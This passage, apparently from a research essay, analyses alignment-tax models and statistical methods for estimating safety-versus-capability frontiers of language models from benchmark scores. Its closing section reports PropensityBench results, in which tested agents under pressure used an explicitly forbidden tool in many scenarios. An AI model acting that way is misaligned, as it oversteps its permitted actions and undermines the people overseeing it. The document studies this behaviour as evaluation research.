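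In a variant that kept adding the vector during generation, the 7B model sometimes produced degenerate text, even when the safety judge scored it well. A capability score for the same setting would reveal this failure.

### Young's geometric model

Young proposes a formula for the shape of the curve. It treats safety and capability as two directions in the space of a network's internal states. Training shifts the internal state by a vector. The safety gain is how far the shift goes in the safety direction, and the capability change is how far it goes in the capability direction. The shift has length at most B, because developers usually penalise training that moves a model far from where it started.

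Let a be the angle between the two directions and c the capability change. To find the largest safety gain for a given c, draw the capability direction along the horizontal axis. The safety direction then has a horizontal part cos(a) and a vertical part sin(a). A shift with horizontal part c and vertical part y has a safety gain of c × cos(a) + y × sin(a). By Pythagoras, y can be at most √(B² − c²), so the best possible result is:

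safety gain = c × cos(a) + sin(a) × √(B² − c²)

The gain reaches its maximum, B, when the whole shift points in the safety direction. The capability change is then B × cos(a), which is positive for angles below 90 degrees and negative for angles above. With B = 1, two angles on either side of 90 degrees give these results:

| Capability change | Best safety gain at 60° | Best safety gain at 120° |
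|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

At 60 degrees, the safest model is also 0.5 more capable than the original. The frontier runs from there to a capability change of +1, so the tax is negative at every point on it. At 120 degrees, the safest model has lost 0.5 of capability. The first 0.87 of safety requires no loss of capability, and each equal gain after that requires a larger loss than the one before. Giving up the first 0.1 of capability adds 0.046 of safety, while giving up the last 0.1 adds only 0.006.

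Young summarises the trade-off with a tax rate, which for a single capability equals cos²(a). This is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, because squaring removes the sign. The rate correctly gives the amount of safety available without losing capability, B × √(1 − rate), which is 0.87 in both cases. But it doesn't show whether an intervention makes the model more or less capable. The rates for individual tasks have the same flaw, since Young squares those too. Reporting cos(a) instead would fix this.

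The missing sign also affects Young's description of the extreme cases. The paper calls the trade-off "linear and unavoidable" when the angle is zero, but the formula then gives safety gain = c, because cos(0) = 1 and sin(0) = 0. Safety rises by the same amount as capability, which is the opposite of a trade-off. The unavoidable trade-off comes at 180 degrees, where safety gain = −c. The paper's wording would make sense if its safety direction pointed towards danger, as when knowledge of chemistry overlaps with knowledge of chemical weapons. Removing the danger would then remove the capability too, but the safety gain in the formula would need a minus sign.

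Under this model, the original network can also improve on both scores unless the angle is exactly 180 degrees. At 120 degrees, for example, one permitted shift raises both by 0.5. A network that has had little training may have this room to improve, but it is less likely for one whose developers have already worked hard on both scores.

### How well the model fits the evidence

Young's formula assumes linearity, meaning that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction and that moving twice as far has twice the effect. Young acknowledges that this can hold only for small changes, and that the model describes average behaviour rather than the worst case, which matters most under attack. The paper contains no experiments. Young shows that earlier findings fit the geometry but doesn't count them as evidence, since many other models would fit them too.

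Some of the evidence fits Young's claims only loosely. Young says the exceptions to NSPO's low tax are in mathematics and coding, although its largest drop in points was on AlpacaEval. Young also says Huang and colleagues showed that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but they tested only benchmarks chosen to measure reasoning.

Two other results are hard to reconcile with linearity. Steering is the intervention closest to Young's model, since it adds a vector to the internal state. In a linear model, more steering would keep adding safety, but some of the safety gain disappeared when the strength rose from 2.0 to 2.5. If effects were proportional, averaging a model's weights with its earlier weights would also keep only a proportional part of the reward gain. Lin and colleagues report that their recommended average reduced the tax without hurting alignment performance. The reward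 may have levelled off during training, which would weaken this second point.

Researchers could measure the safety direction and several capability directions before any safety training, use the signed angles between them to predict which benchmark scores will rise and which will fall, and then compare those predictions with the scores after training. If the predictions were accurate, developers could estimate the alignment tax before paying for the training.

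### A tax that varies with capability

So far, the curves describe one model at a time. For planning, it matters more how the tax will change as models become more capable. One way to approach this is to estimate how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability, as a share of the spending on capability. This "tax" is measured in resources rather than lost benchmark points.

Suppose developers have spent 100 units on capability and need to spend 10 on safety, a tax of 10%. When capability spending reaches 1,000, the tax depends on the kind of problem. If the first 10 units produced a lasting solution, the tax has fallen to 1%. If safety work has to keep pace, as in computer security, where every new system brings new weaknesses, developers need to spend 100 units and the tax is still 10%. If the problem's difficulty grows faster than capability, they might need to spend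 300 units, a tax of 30%. The tax could also peak during a difficult period and fall once researchers solve the main problems. A constant tax and a one-off solution are two possible shapes for the curve of tax against capability, and a policy that always spends 10% on safety would fail wherever the curve rises above 10%.

The main objection is that capability alone doesn't determine how much safety work is necessary. Equally capable systems may have very different designs, and a new method can suddenly change the requirement, as NSPO might for ordinary chat models. The function also needs a fixed standard of "safe enough", since each tolerated level of risk has its own curve. Research is also a one-off cost, while filters add a cost to every request, so the share depends on how widely people use the system.

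Young's model suggests one way the tax might fall. A network with more dimensions has more room to keep unrelated concepts apart. If the directions of unrelated concepts are random, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/d in a network with d dimensions. At d = 4,096, 400 unrelated capabilities would then add about 0.1 to the tax rate, and half that at d = 8,192. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain, as in Young's example of persuasion, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation.

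To test this, researchers would need to apply the same safety training to models of several sizes from one family and plot the tax for each task. Comparing existing studies isn't a substitute. Lin and colleagues found a tax in a 3-billion-parameter model and Huang and colleagues found one in 32-billion-parameter models, but the two studies used different training, data and benchmarks.

### Whether the tax can be negative

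*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the best outcome is a safety technique that makes models more capable. Developers would then adopt it even if they didn't care about safety, because they would fall behind competitors without it. Its main example is RLHF, which made chat models less toxic. The major laboratories all adopted RLHF because it also made chat models far more useful than the base models they were built on. Its other examples include OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, which improved on both multi-step problems and a test of jailbreak resistance.

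The o1 example doesn't generalise easily, since the reasoning training behind s1.1-32B cut its safety score from 83.3 to 39.6. More reasoning training can evidently go with more or less safety, depending on what else the training contains.

The main objection to the RLHF example came from a commenter on the essay, who pointed out that RLHF rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together. Training for helpfulness may produce all of the capability gain while training for harmlessness still reduces capability. On this view, the baseline should be the same model after RLHF for helpfulness alone, not the raw model. The essay replies that some techniques inherently improve both, and that RLHF changes far more than what a model refuses.

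Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with DPO on safety labels and, separately, on helpfulness labels from the same dataset, so their results allow a rough version of the comparison the commenter wanted. Measured from the original model, the tax of safety training was 4.7 points, averaged over seven benchmarks. Helpfulness training lowered the same average by 5.4 points, so measured from the helpfulness-trained model, the tax of safety training was −0.7 points, and the safety score was 40 points higher. The starting point proposed in the objection therefore doesn't always produce a positive tax. But a competent developer wouldn't use helpfulness training that lowers the benchmark average, and better helpfulness training could easily make the tax positive.

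Another commenter argued for comparing different uses of the same money. If a laboratory spends its budget on a safety technique that raises capability by four points, when ordinary research could have raised it by ten, it has given up six points even though its model improved. The essay answers that some safety techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities, but it gives no example with costs.

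A third commenter distinguishes the effect of safety work on today's models from the difficulty of building safe advanced AI. Safety research can make current models more useful on average even if the easiest route to a very powerful system is still unsafe. The authors' reply accepts the distinction and adds that techniques with a negative tax would still help if they were powerful enough to draw developers towards the safer route.

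## Estimating the frontier from a few models

The frontiers in the previous sections are drawn through tested models and settings. Developers could build other models or tune the same ones differently, and repeating the same test would give slightly different scores. A frontier drawn from test results is therefore an estimate, and one based on 18 models and 44 test tasks is rough.

### Observed and attainable frontiers

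The observed frontier is drawn from the measured scores of the tested models. The attainable frontier is the edge of the attainable set, with no measurement noise. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for crowd simulations. They define a simulation's frontier by its expected errors over all admissible settings, then estimate it from a finite number of settings, averaging the errors for each setting over random seeds.

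The relevant frontier depends on the question. A buyer can only choose a model that exists, so the observed frontier is enough once they allow for noise. A claim that safety and capability conflict, or that a new method moves beyond the frontier, is about the attainable frontier.

### Two errors in opposite directions

A frontier estimated from too few models is too low. If the scores contained no noise, every tested model would lie in the attainable set, so the observed frontier could never be above the attainable one. Each additional model would either raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

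In the 18-model table of AgentHarm safety and GPQA accuracy, the estimated frontier rises slowly as more models are tested. Eight of the models have a GPQA accuracy of 50% or more. Testing just one of these, picked at random, would give a safety score of 0.55 on average. The best score would average 0.62 with two models and 0.69 with four, and it is 0.77 with all eight. The estimate was still rising at eight models, so there is little reason to think that eight were enough to reach the limit.

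Noise makes the estimated frontier too high, because the frontier consists of the highest scores and some of those are high by luck. Suppose several models are equally safe and each measured score has a standard error of 0.06. The best score will be too high by about 0.03 on average with two models, 0.06 with four and 0.09 with ten. Zhao and colleagues point out that this bias is larger when each score comes from fewer runs.

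The two errors don't reliably cancel. Testing more models reduces the first but makes it more likely that one will score high by luck. Adding tasks or repeating runs reduces only the second error.

### From inputs and outputs to two goods

Economists developed most frontier estimators for firms that turn an input, such as labour, into an output, such as delivered parcels. A firm is efficient if it produces a lot from a little. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, give the simplest estimator, which takes the largest output among firms that use no more than a given input x:

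best output at x = largest y(i) among firms with x(i) ≤ x

Capability is not an input in this sense, because more of it is better. Using GPQA accuracy as x would give the best safety score among models with *at most* a given capability. Because of Llama-3.1-8B, that score is 0.89 at every accuracy from 30.4% upwards, and o3-mini's higher capability would be counted as wasted input.

The solution is to treat missing capability as the input, for example 100 minus the GPQA accuracy. "No more input" then means "at least as capable":

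best safety at c = largest s(i) among models with c(i) ≥ c

The same substitution works for the other estimators built for an input and an output. If an estimator also requires output to rise with input, its curve must fall as capability rises when higher is better for both scores.

### The staircase and the convex hull

The graph of the last formula is a staircase, which economists call the free disposal hull. For the 18 models, its height is 0.89 up to a GPQA accuracy of 30.4%, 0.81 up to 33.3%, 0.78 up to 46.7% and 0.77 up to 77.2%. The formula gives no estimate above 77.2%, because no model in the table is more capable than o3-mini.

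The staircase assumes free disposability, meaning that if a pair of scores is attainable, so is any pair that is worse on both. This is plausible, since developers can always make a model worse. The staircase also assumes that the scores contain no noise, and a single extreme score can move it a long way.

The staircase works with any number of models but improves slowly as more are added. Daouia and colleagues show that the rate depends on how common firms are near the frontier. If firms are about as common at the frontier as just below it, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of firms, so halving it takes four times as many firms. Halving the error takes eight times as many if firms thin out in proportion to their distance from the frontier, and sixteen times as many if they thin out with the square of that distance. Few developers get the best out of every known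 method, so the slower rates seem more realistic for language models.

The convex hull also fills in the dents between frontier models. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022) applies the standard method for this, data envelopment analysis, to 14 language models. The method compares each model with weighted combinations of the others and gives it an efficiency between 0 and 1. The inputs can be resources such as training time and the number of parameters, and the outputs are test results.

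An analyst can use the method with two goods and no input by giving every model the same amount of one dummy input. A model's efficiency then depends on how far both its scores could grow, in equal proportion, before reaching the hull. Claude-3-Haiku's scores could grow by 8% before reaching the line from o3-mini to Llama-3.1-8B, so its efficiency is 1/1.08, or 0.93. Llama-3.1-70B also gets 0.93.

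The hull is never below the staircase. At a GPQA accuracy of 50%, the hull is at 0.84 and the staircase is at 0.77. The extra 0.07 is real only if random mixtures of models count as attainable, and they don't for an operator worried about persistent attackers.

### Partial frontiers

Partial frontiers reduce the influence of extreme scores by estimating a level slightly below the maximum. The order-m version is the average safety score of the safest of m models drawn at random from those with at least a given capability. With m = 4 and sampling with replacement, the estimate at a GPQA accuracy of 50% is 0.67. Removing o3-mini from the table lowers this to 0.60, while the staircase drops from 0.77 to 0.62. The order-m estimate is more stable, but it rises with m, which has no natural value. At m = 10, it is 0.73.

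The order-alpha version uses a quantile instead. With alpha at 0.75, the estimate is the lowest safety score that at least 75% of the sufficiently capable models do not exceed. Six of the eight models above 50% on GPQA score 0.61 or less, so the estimate at that capability level is 0.61. Removing o3-mini does not change it.

This estimator can produce a curve that rises as the capability requirement gets stricter. That makes no sense for a frontier, because every model that meets the stricter requirement also meets the looser one. At a GPQA accuracy of 66.3%, for example, only three models are capable enough, and the 0.75 quantile of their three scores is the highest, 0.77, so the curve rises from 0.61 to 0.77. *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* (Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou, 2022) notes that order-alpha curves need not be monotone and reports a violation in data on American power plants.

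The order-alpha curve is estimated at each input level from all units on one side of that level, while quantile regression fits one curve to the whole sample, with a chosen share of the points below it. The order-alpha curve need not split the data in that proportion. In the paper's simulations, it performed worst at low quantiles, which matters less here because a frontier is a high quantile. A larger drawback for benchmark scores is that partial frontier studies usually assume there is no noise and count every gap below the frontier as inefficiency.

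### Separating noise from shortfall

Stochastic frontier models allow for both. For a model with capability c, they assume:

measured safety = f(c) + noise − shortfall

Here f is the attainable frontier. The noise can be positive or negative, while the shortfall is never below zero. The analyst chooses a form for f, such as a straight line, and a distribution for the noise and for the shortfall. These are commonly a normal distribution for the noise and the positive half of one for the shortfall. Maximum likelihood then finds the parameters that make the observed scores most probable. Unlike the staircase, the fitted frontier can pass below a model whose score was raised by noise.

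The method distinguishes noise from shortfall mainly by asymmetry, since noise scatters scores evenly around the curve and shortfall stretches them downwards. Skewness measures this asymmetry, and is 0 for symmetric noise alone and about −1 for shortfall alone. With the simplest possible frontier, a flat line, the 18 safety scores have a skewness of −0.11 with a standard error of 0.54, which is compatible with either noise alone or shortfall alone.

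With benchmark data, unlike data on firms, the number of test tasks sets an upper limit on part of the noise, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate all of it from asymmetry. But the analyst still has to guess f and the distribution of the shortfall, and 18 models are too few to test those guesses.

### A high quantile fitted to 7,000 models

Quantile regression needs fewer assumptions about distributions but much more data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is its largest application to language models. It estimates the benchmark score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of computation for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. It uses scores on six benchmarks from about 7,000 checkpoints dated 2022 to 2026, most of them fine-tuned by other people from openly available models.

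For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that can rise but never fall:

score = y0 + L / (1 + e^−(a + b·z))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training computation, y0 is the curve's floor, L is the most it can rise above that floor, and a and b set where and how steeply it rises. The fit minimises a total penalty, to which each score above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve and each score below adds 0.02 times its distance. This places about 98% of the scores below the curve. At 10²⁴ training operations, the curves give estimated attainable scores of 0.83 on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 0.54 on hard mathematics problems and 0.42 on GPQA.

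Zhang and colleagues checked the curves by fitting them to models from one period and counting how many models from the next period fell below them. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA, that share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models exceeded the curve too often in mathematics, where the frontier was moving, and to a lesser extent on IFEval. Averaged over benchmarks and periods, the coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that did not vary with computation.

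These errors are small relative to the 98% of models that should fall below the curve, but not relative to the 2% that should fall above it. If coverage is off by up to two points, the share of models above the curve could be anywhere from 0% to 4%. The check therefore shows that the curve stays near the top of the range of models from one period to the next, but it gives less information about how far the best models rise above it.

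Zhang and colleagues give four reasons for fitting a high quantile instead of the maximum. First, the maximum tends to rise with the number of models, so a level of computation that many people used would look better than it is. Second, later data can test whether 98% of models fall below the quantile, while a curve through maxima gives no comparable prediction. Third, outliers can distort the maximum. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.83 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 0.36. The outlier's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", though Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why it scored so high. Fourth, a developer planning a budget needs to know what a competent team can reliably achieve, and the luckiest run is a poor guide to that.

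The fourth reason depends on the purpose of the estimate. If a critic says that no model can be both very safe and very capable, a single genuine exception refutes the claim, however unusual that model is. The maximum is the right target for answering this critic, provided that somebody retests the exceptional model.

### Why 18 safety scores cannot support such a quantile

The curves of Zhang and colleagues relate an input to capability and don't include safety scores. To adapt the method, an analyst would put capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, and allow the curve to slope downward. Capability scores have their own test noise, which tends to flatten a fitted curve. The choice of axis also matters, because the 0.98 quantile of safety at each level of capability is a different curve from the 0.98 quantile of capability at each level of safety.

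The main obstacle is the small number of models. With 18 models, the expected number above the true 0.98-quantile curve is only 0.36. If the models were independent, there would be a 70% chance (0.98¹⁸) that none of them was above it, and a sample would need 149 models for a 95% chance of containing at least one. A flat 0.98-quantile line fitted to 18 models runs through the highest score, so the method gives the same result as the maximum it was supposed to replace. A curve with four free parameters would have even more freedom to fit individual models.

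The 18 models are also not independent. Six come from OpenAI, three from Meta and three from Mistral, and models from one company share data and training methods. A lower quantile would be easier to estimate, but leaving five models above the curve would mean using the 72nd percentile, which is too low to represent a frontier.

Careful selection can reduce the number of tests needed. Zhang and colleagues' procedure picks models across the whole range of computation, favouring those most informative about the shape of the curve. It recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with 5% on two benchmarks. But it chose from many hundreds of models, and nobody has run the agent-safety tests on that many. An evaluator who can test ten more models can still use the idea by choosing some that score above 50% on GPQA, where a single model determines the frontier.

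### How much depends on one model

Among models with a GPQA accuracy of 50% or more, o3-mini has the best safety score, 0.77. Without it, the best score would be Gemini-2.5-Flash's 0.62. Leaving out any of the other seven models above 50% doesn't change the best score.

An analyst can also leave out all of a company's models at once, which makes more sense when related models succeed or fail together. Without OpenAI's six models, the frontier has five members, including Gemini-2.5-Flash and Nova-Pro. Without Meta's three models, the frontier has only two members, o3-mini and Claude-3-Haiku, and the highest safety score drops from 0.89 to 0.81.

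The bootstrap generalises this by drawing 18 models from the table at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputing the frontier each time. A given model is missing from 36% of draws. The best safety score among models above 50% on GPQA is therefore 0.77 in 64% of draws and lower in the rest.

The frontier estimated from redrawn models is never higher than the original, because redrawing the same models can't produce one that nobody tested. This method therefore measures how fragile the estimate is, but not how far below the attainable frontier it might be. Daouia and colleagues offer a way to estimate that shortfall for firms. Their method uses how the gaps between the top scores change further down the ranking to infer how quickly firms become sparser towards the frontier, and then extrapolates.

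Their simplest formula needs more data than the eight models provide. It should return a positive number that describes the thinning. Using the first, second and fourth highest safety scores (0.77, 0.62 and 0.60), it gives −0.34, which is impossible under the theory. Using the second, fourth and eighth (0.62, 0.60 and 0.39), it gives 0.29.

### How much depends on the test tasks

Wang and colleagues calculated each AgentHarm score from 44 tasks. Each task contributes a value between 0 and 1, so for a model with safety score s, the standard error from the choice of tasks is at most:

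√(s × (1 − s) / 44)

The error is at most 0.063 for o3-mini, 0.062 for Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.075 for models that score near 0.5. It reaches this maximum if the model either fully completes or fully fails each task, and is smaller if the model partially completes some tasks.

Llama-3.1-70B is on the frontier because it scores 0.01 higher than o3-mini. If the errors of the two scores are independent and as large as possible, the standard error of the difference is 0.089, about nine times the difference itself. The probability that Llama-3.1-70B is safer than o3-mini is then about 54%.

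Dominance between two models can have a probability too. Khosravi, Raß and Teich (2019), in *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe the usual calculation, which multiplies the probabilities that one option is better on each score. In the table, Gemini-2.5-Flash dominates GPT-4.1 by 2.0 points of GPQA accuracy and 0.02 of safety. If the accuracies come from one pass through GPQA's 198-question version, the probability that Gemini is really more capable is about 66%, and the probability that it is really safer is about 58%:

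0.66 × 0.58 = 0.38

The probability that GPT-4.1 instead dominates Gemini is 0.34 × 0.42 = 0.14. In just under half of cases, neither model dominates the other.

Khosravi and colleagues warn that multiplying is valid only if the errors in the scores are independent, and they prefer to compare each score separately against a threshold. For language models, the errors can be linked when one fault affects both tests. If a provider's server cut off long answers, for example, a model would lose marks on GPQA and complete fewer harmful tasks, so it would seem both less capable and safer than it is.

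### The probability of being undominated

The probability that no model dominates a given model doesn't follow from the pairwise figures, because the comparisons are linked. If o3-mini was lucky, it dominates too many models at once. Resampling takes care of this:

1. Draw 44 tasks at random from the 44, with replacement, and use the same draw for every model. Do the same with the GPQA questions.
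2. Recompute all the scores and find the frontier.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often each model is on the frontier.

Using the same tasks for every model matters because some tasks are easier to complete than others. If the sample includes many easy tasks, all the models look less safe, but their order changes little.

This procedure requires the result of every task. An analyst who has only the averages in the table can approximate it by drawing each safety score from a normal distribution around its published value. The next table shows the results of this approximation with GPQA accuracy held fixed. One column uses the largest possible standard errors, independent between models. The other uses half of those, which is about how large the errors would be if the task results were 70% as spread out as all-or-nothing results and had a correlation of 0.5 between models.

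| Model | On the observed frontier | Probability of being undominated, largest noise | Probability of being undominated, half the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 73% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | 41% | 50% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | yes | 38% | 61% |
| Nova-Pro | no | 38% | 33% |
| Nova-Lite | no | 22% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | no | 6% | under 1% |

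None of the other 11 models exceeds 4% in either column. o3-mini is certain to be on the frontier because no other model has a higher GPQA accuracy, and Llama-3.1-8B's place is fairly safe. The plot puts only one of Llama-3.1-70B and Nova-Pro on the frontier, but the data hardly support this distinction. With the largest noise, their probabilities of being on it are 41% and 38%.

The order of Nova-Pro and Llama-3.1-70B on GPQA is just as uncertain. Nova-Pro is ahead by 0.2 points, less than half a question out of 198. If Llama-3.1-70B were actually more capable, the probabilities would be 52% and 23%.

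These figures leave out some sources of error. Wang and colleagues note that resampling tasks or companies does not capture how much the scores would vary if the models were run again. The providers who reported the GPQA accuracies may also have tested under different conditions. Centring each distribution on the published score treats that score as unbiased, but models on the frontier are there partly because random error favoured them.

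### A band around the frontier

The same redraws give a range for the height of the frontier. For each redraw, the analyst records the best safety score at several levels of capability, then takes the middle 95% of the values at each level. The ranges below use the largest noise for the redrawn tasks, and treat redrawn models separately:

| GPQA accuracy of at least | Best observed safety | Median, tasks redrawn | 95% range, tasks redrawn | 95% range, models redrawn |
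|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67–0.89 | 0.60–0.77 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.75–0.93 | 0.75–0.78 |
| 30% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83–0.98 | 0.77–0.89 |

In the second row, the median is 0.05 higher than the observed score. Four models there have safety scores between 0.75 and 0.78, and each redraw adds new noise to all of them and keeps the highest. This selects lucky models, so the whole range is too high. Subtracting the 0.05 is a common correction, but it would put the frontier at 0.73, below what o3-mini scored at a much higher GPQA accuracy.

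Splitting the tasks is more reliable. The analyst picks the safest model on 22 of the tasks and measures its score on the other 22, so luck on the first set doesn't inflate the result. Scoring on only half the tasks is less precise, and raises the standard error of a score near 0.77 to as much as 0.09.

Each range in the table applies to one level of capability. A band made of these ranges contains the whole frontier less than 95% of the time, because the frontier could fall outside it at any of several levels.

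Vertical ranges also suit noise in the safety score better than noise in capability, and they give no information about the frontier to the right of the most capable model. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Random Pareto front surfaces*, treat the axes alike. They fix a reference point below and to the left of the relevant models and draw rays from it towards the upper right. A staircase frontier crosses each ray exactly once, so the distances from the reference point to the crossings describe the frontier completely. If the scores are uncertain, each distance is a random number with its own mean and quantiles. Joining a low quantile across the rays, and then a high one, gives the two edges of a band. The analyst has to choose the reference point, as with the area under a frontier, and the directions of the rays depend on the scales of the axes.

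### What a plot should report

Zhao and colleagues ask researchers who compare frontiers to state how many settings and how many seeds are behind each one, because those numbers control the two opposing errors. For a plot of safety against capability, the equivalents are the number of models and the number of tasks and runs per model. A reader also needs to know:

- how the researchers chose the models, which ones they left out and why, and when they ran the tests;
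- whether all the scores on an axis come from the same protocol, or whether some come from the developers;
- the unrounded scores with their standard errors, and preferably the result of every task, so that other people can redraw them;
- which estimator drew the line, and whether it counts mixtures of models as attainable;
- each model's probability of being undominated, including models just off the frontier;
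- how far the frontier moves when its most influential model, or that model's developer, is left out;
- separate bands for redrawn tasks and redrawn models, because more tasks would narrow only the first.

Researchers should also state in advance the largest difference they will treat as a tie, because it isn't practical to settle every close call with more testing. To make the 0.01 safety difference between o3-mini and Llama-3.1-70B twice as large as its standard error, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 14,000 tasks instead of 44, or about 3,500 with half the noise. If they treated safety differences of up to 0.02 as ties, o3-mini would dominate Llama-3.1-70B without further testing.

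## Comparing released models that differ in capability

A buyer can use the frontier to see whether a model is safer than every other model that is at least as capable. Someone judging a developer's safety work usually wants to know instead whether the model is safer than is normal for its capability. This requires a trend line showing the average safety score at each level of capability. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

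### Above the trend and still dominated

Let t(c) be the height of the trend line at capability c. For a model A, the two measures are:

distance from trend = s(A) − t(c(A))

margin = s(A) − largest s(B) among other models B with c(B) ≥ c(A)

A positive margin means that no other model dominates A, and a negative margin means that at least one does.

Suppose the trend line gives a safety score of 50 at capability 40 and 70 at capability 80. Model X has capability 40 and safety 60, ten points above the line. Model Y has capability 80 and safety 68, two points below it. Y scores higher on both measures, so it dominates X even though only X is above the trend. X's developer may have done better safety work, but Y is the better choice for a buyer.

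The same thing happens in the 18-model table of AgentHarm safety and GPQA accuracy. A straight line fitted by least squares starts at 0.449 and rises by 0.023 for every ten points of GPQA accuracy. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Safety | Trend at its capability | Distance from trend | Best safety among others at least as capable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.63 | +0.14 | none | |
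| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.62 | 0.61 | +0.01 | 0.77 | −0.15 |
| Nova-Pro | 0.75 | 0.56 | +0.19 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.56 | +0.22 | 0.77 | +0.01 |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 | 0.55 | +0.21 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.55 | −0.31 | 0.78 | −0.54 |

Nine of the 18 models are above the trend, but other models dominate five of those nine. Nova-Lite is further above the trend than o3-mini, even though o3-mini dominates it.

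The trend and the frontier also depend on different models. If an analyst leaves out Mistral's three models, the frontier doesn't move, because none of them is on it. But the trend line now falls by 0.025 for every ten points of GPQA accuracy instead of rising. Nova-Lite's distance from the trend shrinks from 0.21 to 0.12 and o3-mini's grows from 0.14 to 0.21, so o3-mini is now farther from the trend than Nova-Lite. Leaving out o3-mini instead lowers the frontier by 0.15 at a GPQA accuracy of 50%, but lowers the trend there by only about 0.01. A model can therefore look good against the trend because other developers neglected safety, while its margin depends only on the safest models that are at least as capable.

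### Effective robustness in image classification

Researchers in image classification faced this problem years earlier. Many papers reported methods that made classifiers more robust, meaning more accurate on pictures unlike those in the standard test, but often the new classifier was more accurate on everything. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separated the two effects by testing 204 models under 213 conditions. It plotted each model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test against its accuracy on a changed test, such as ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs meant to reproduce the first.

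The trend line was fitted only to the 78 standard models, which had no special robustness training. A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the changed test minus the accuracy the line predicts from its score on the standard test. A method therefore gets no credit for robustness that any equally accurate model would have had.

The line is straight on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x with ln(x/(1 − x)) and so stretches both ends of the range. On this scale, the step from 50% to 73% is as long as the step from 73% to 88%.

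Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding), and r² was between 0.83 and 0.95 on three other natural test sets. Most of the 86 models with a robustness intervention stayed close to the fitted line. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but their gains were small and uneven. Among the more accurate models, the largest gain was 2.1 percentage points, while one model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data was 0.23 points below the line.

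Taori and colleagues also saw that a model can be above the trend and still be a bad choice. In their hypothetical example, one model drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the changed one, and another drops from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, although the second is better on both tests. They therefore added a second measure, *relative robustness*, which is how much an intervention raises a model's accuracy on the changed test. A useful intervention has to score above zero on both measures.

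Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, often failed the second requirement. On a test that scores the worst of several nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the trend. But the versions built on ResNet50, a common network, scored on average 8.5 points lower on that test than the ordinary ResNet50. If the ordinary network was on the rising trend line, a model above the line that scores lower on the test must also have lower standard accuracy, so the ordinary network dominates it.

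The trend need not be a single straight line. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted the two ranges separately. A safety benchmark built from attacks that had succeeded against one model could produce a similar bend, and a single straight line would then make models look better or worse than they should, depending on which side of the bend they were on.

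Effective robustness remained in use for models released after that study. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes it as a natural metric for how well performance carries over to changed images, and gives the same procedure for computing it. CLIP learned from captioned images, so it differs from the reference models in both training data and method.

The measure is harder to apply to the safety of language models. Almost every released chat model has had some safety training, so there is no equivalent of the 78 standard models, and a trend through released models describes the average of what developers already do. The trend is also much weaker. In the 18-model table, GPQA accuracy accounts for about 2% of the variation in AgentHarm safety, and a typical model is 0.2 away from the line. A model two points above the line was notable in the ImageNet study, but the equivalent distance of 0.02 would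 mean nothing in the AgentHarm table.

### Propensity under pressure

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) also found almost no trend in *PropensityBench*, a larger test of agents from November 2025. They gave each of 12 models two tools that could finish the same task, one safe and one explicitly forbidden. The safe tool always returned an error. Up to 12 messages then put growing pressure on the agent, for example by moving a deadline closer. The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool at any point. It ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 46.9%.

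This design avoids AgentHarm's problem of counting failed attempts as safe. The forbidden tool needs no input and only simulates a dangerous ability, so a model needs little skill to use it.

Sehwag and colleagues plotted the propensity scores against each model's Elo rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about 0.10. They describe it in the text as a correlation between capability and safety, but in the plot's caption as one between capability and propensity, which would reverse its meaning. The sign hardly matters, because capability accounts for about 1% of the variation either way.

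The paper concludes that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. With 12 models, though, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to +0.6. The plot shows that high Elo ratings don't guarantee low propensity, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

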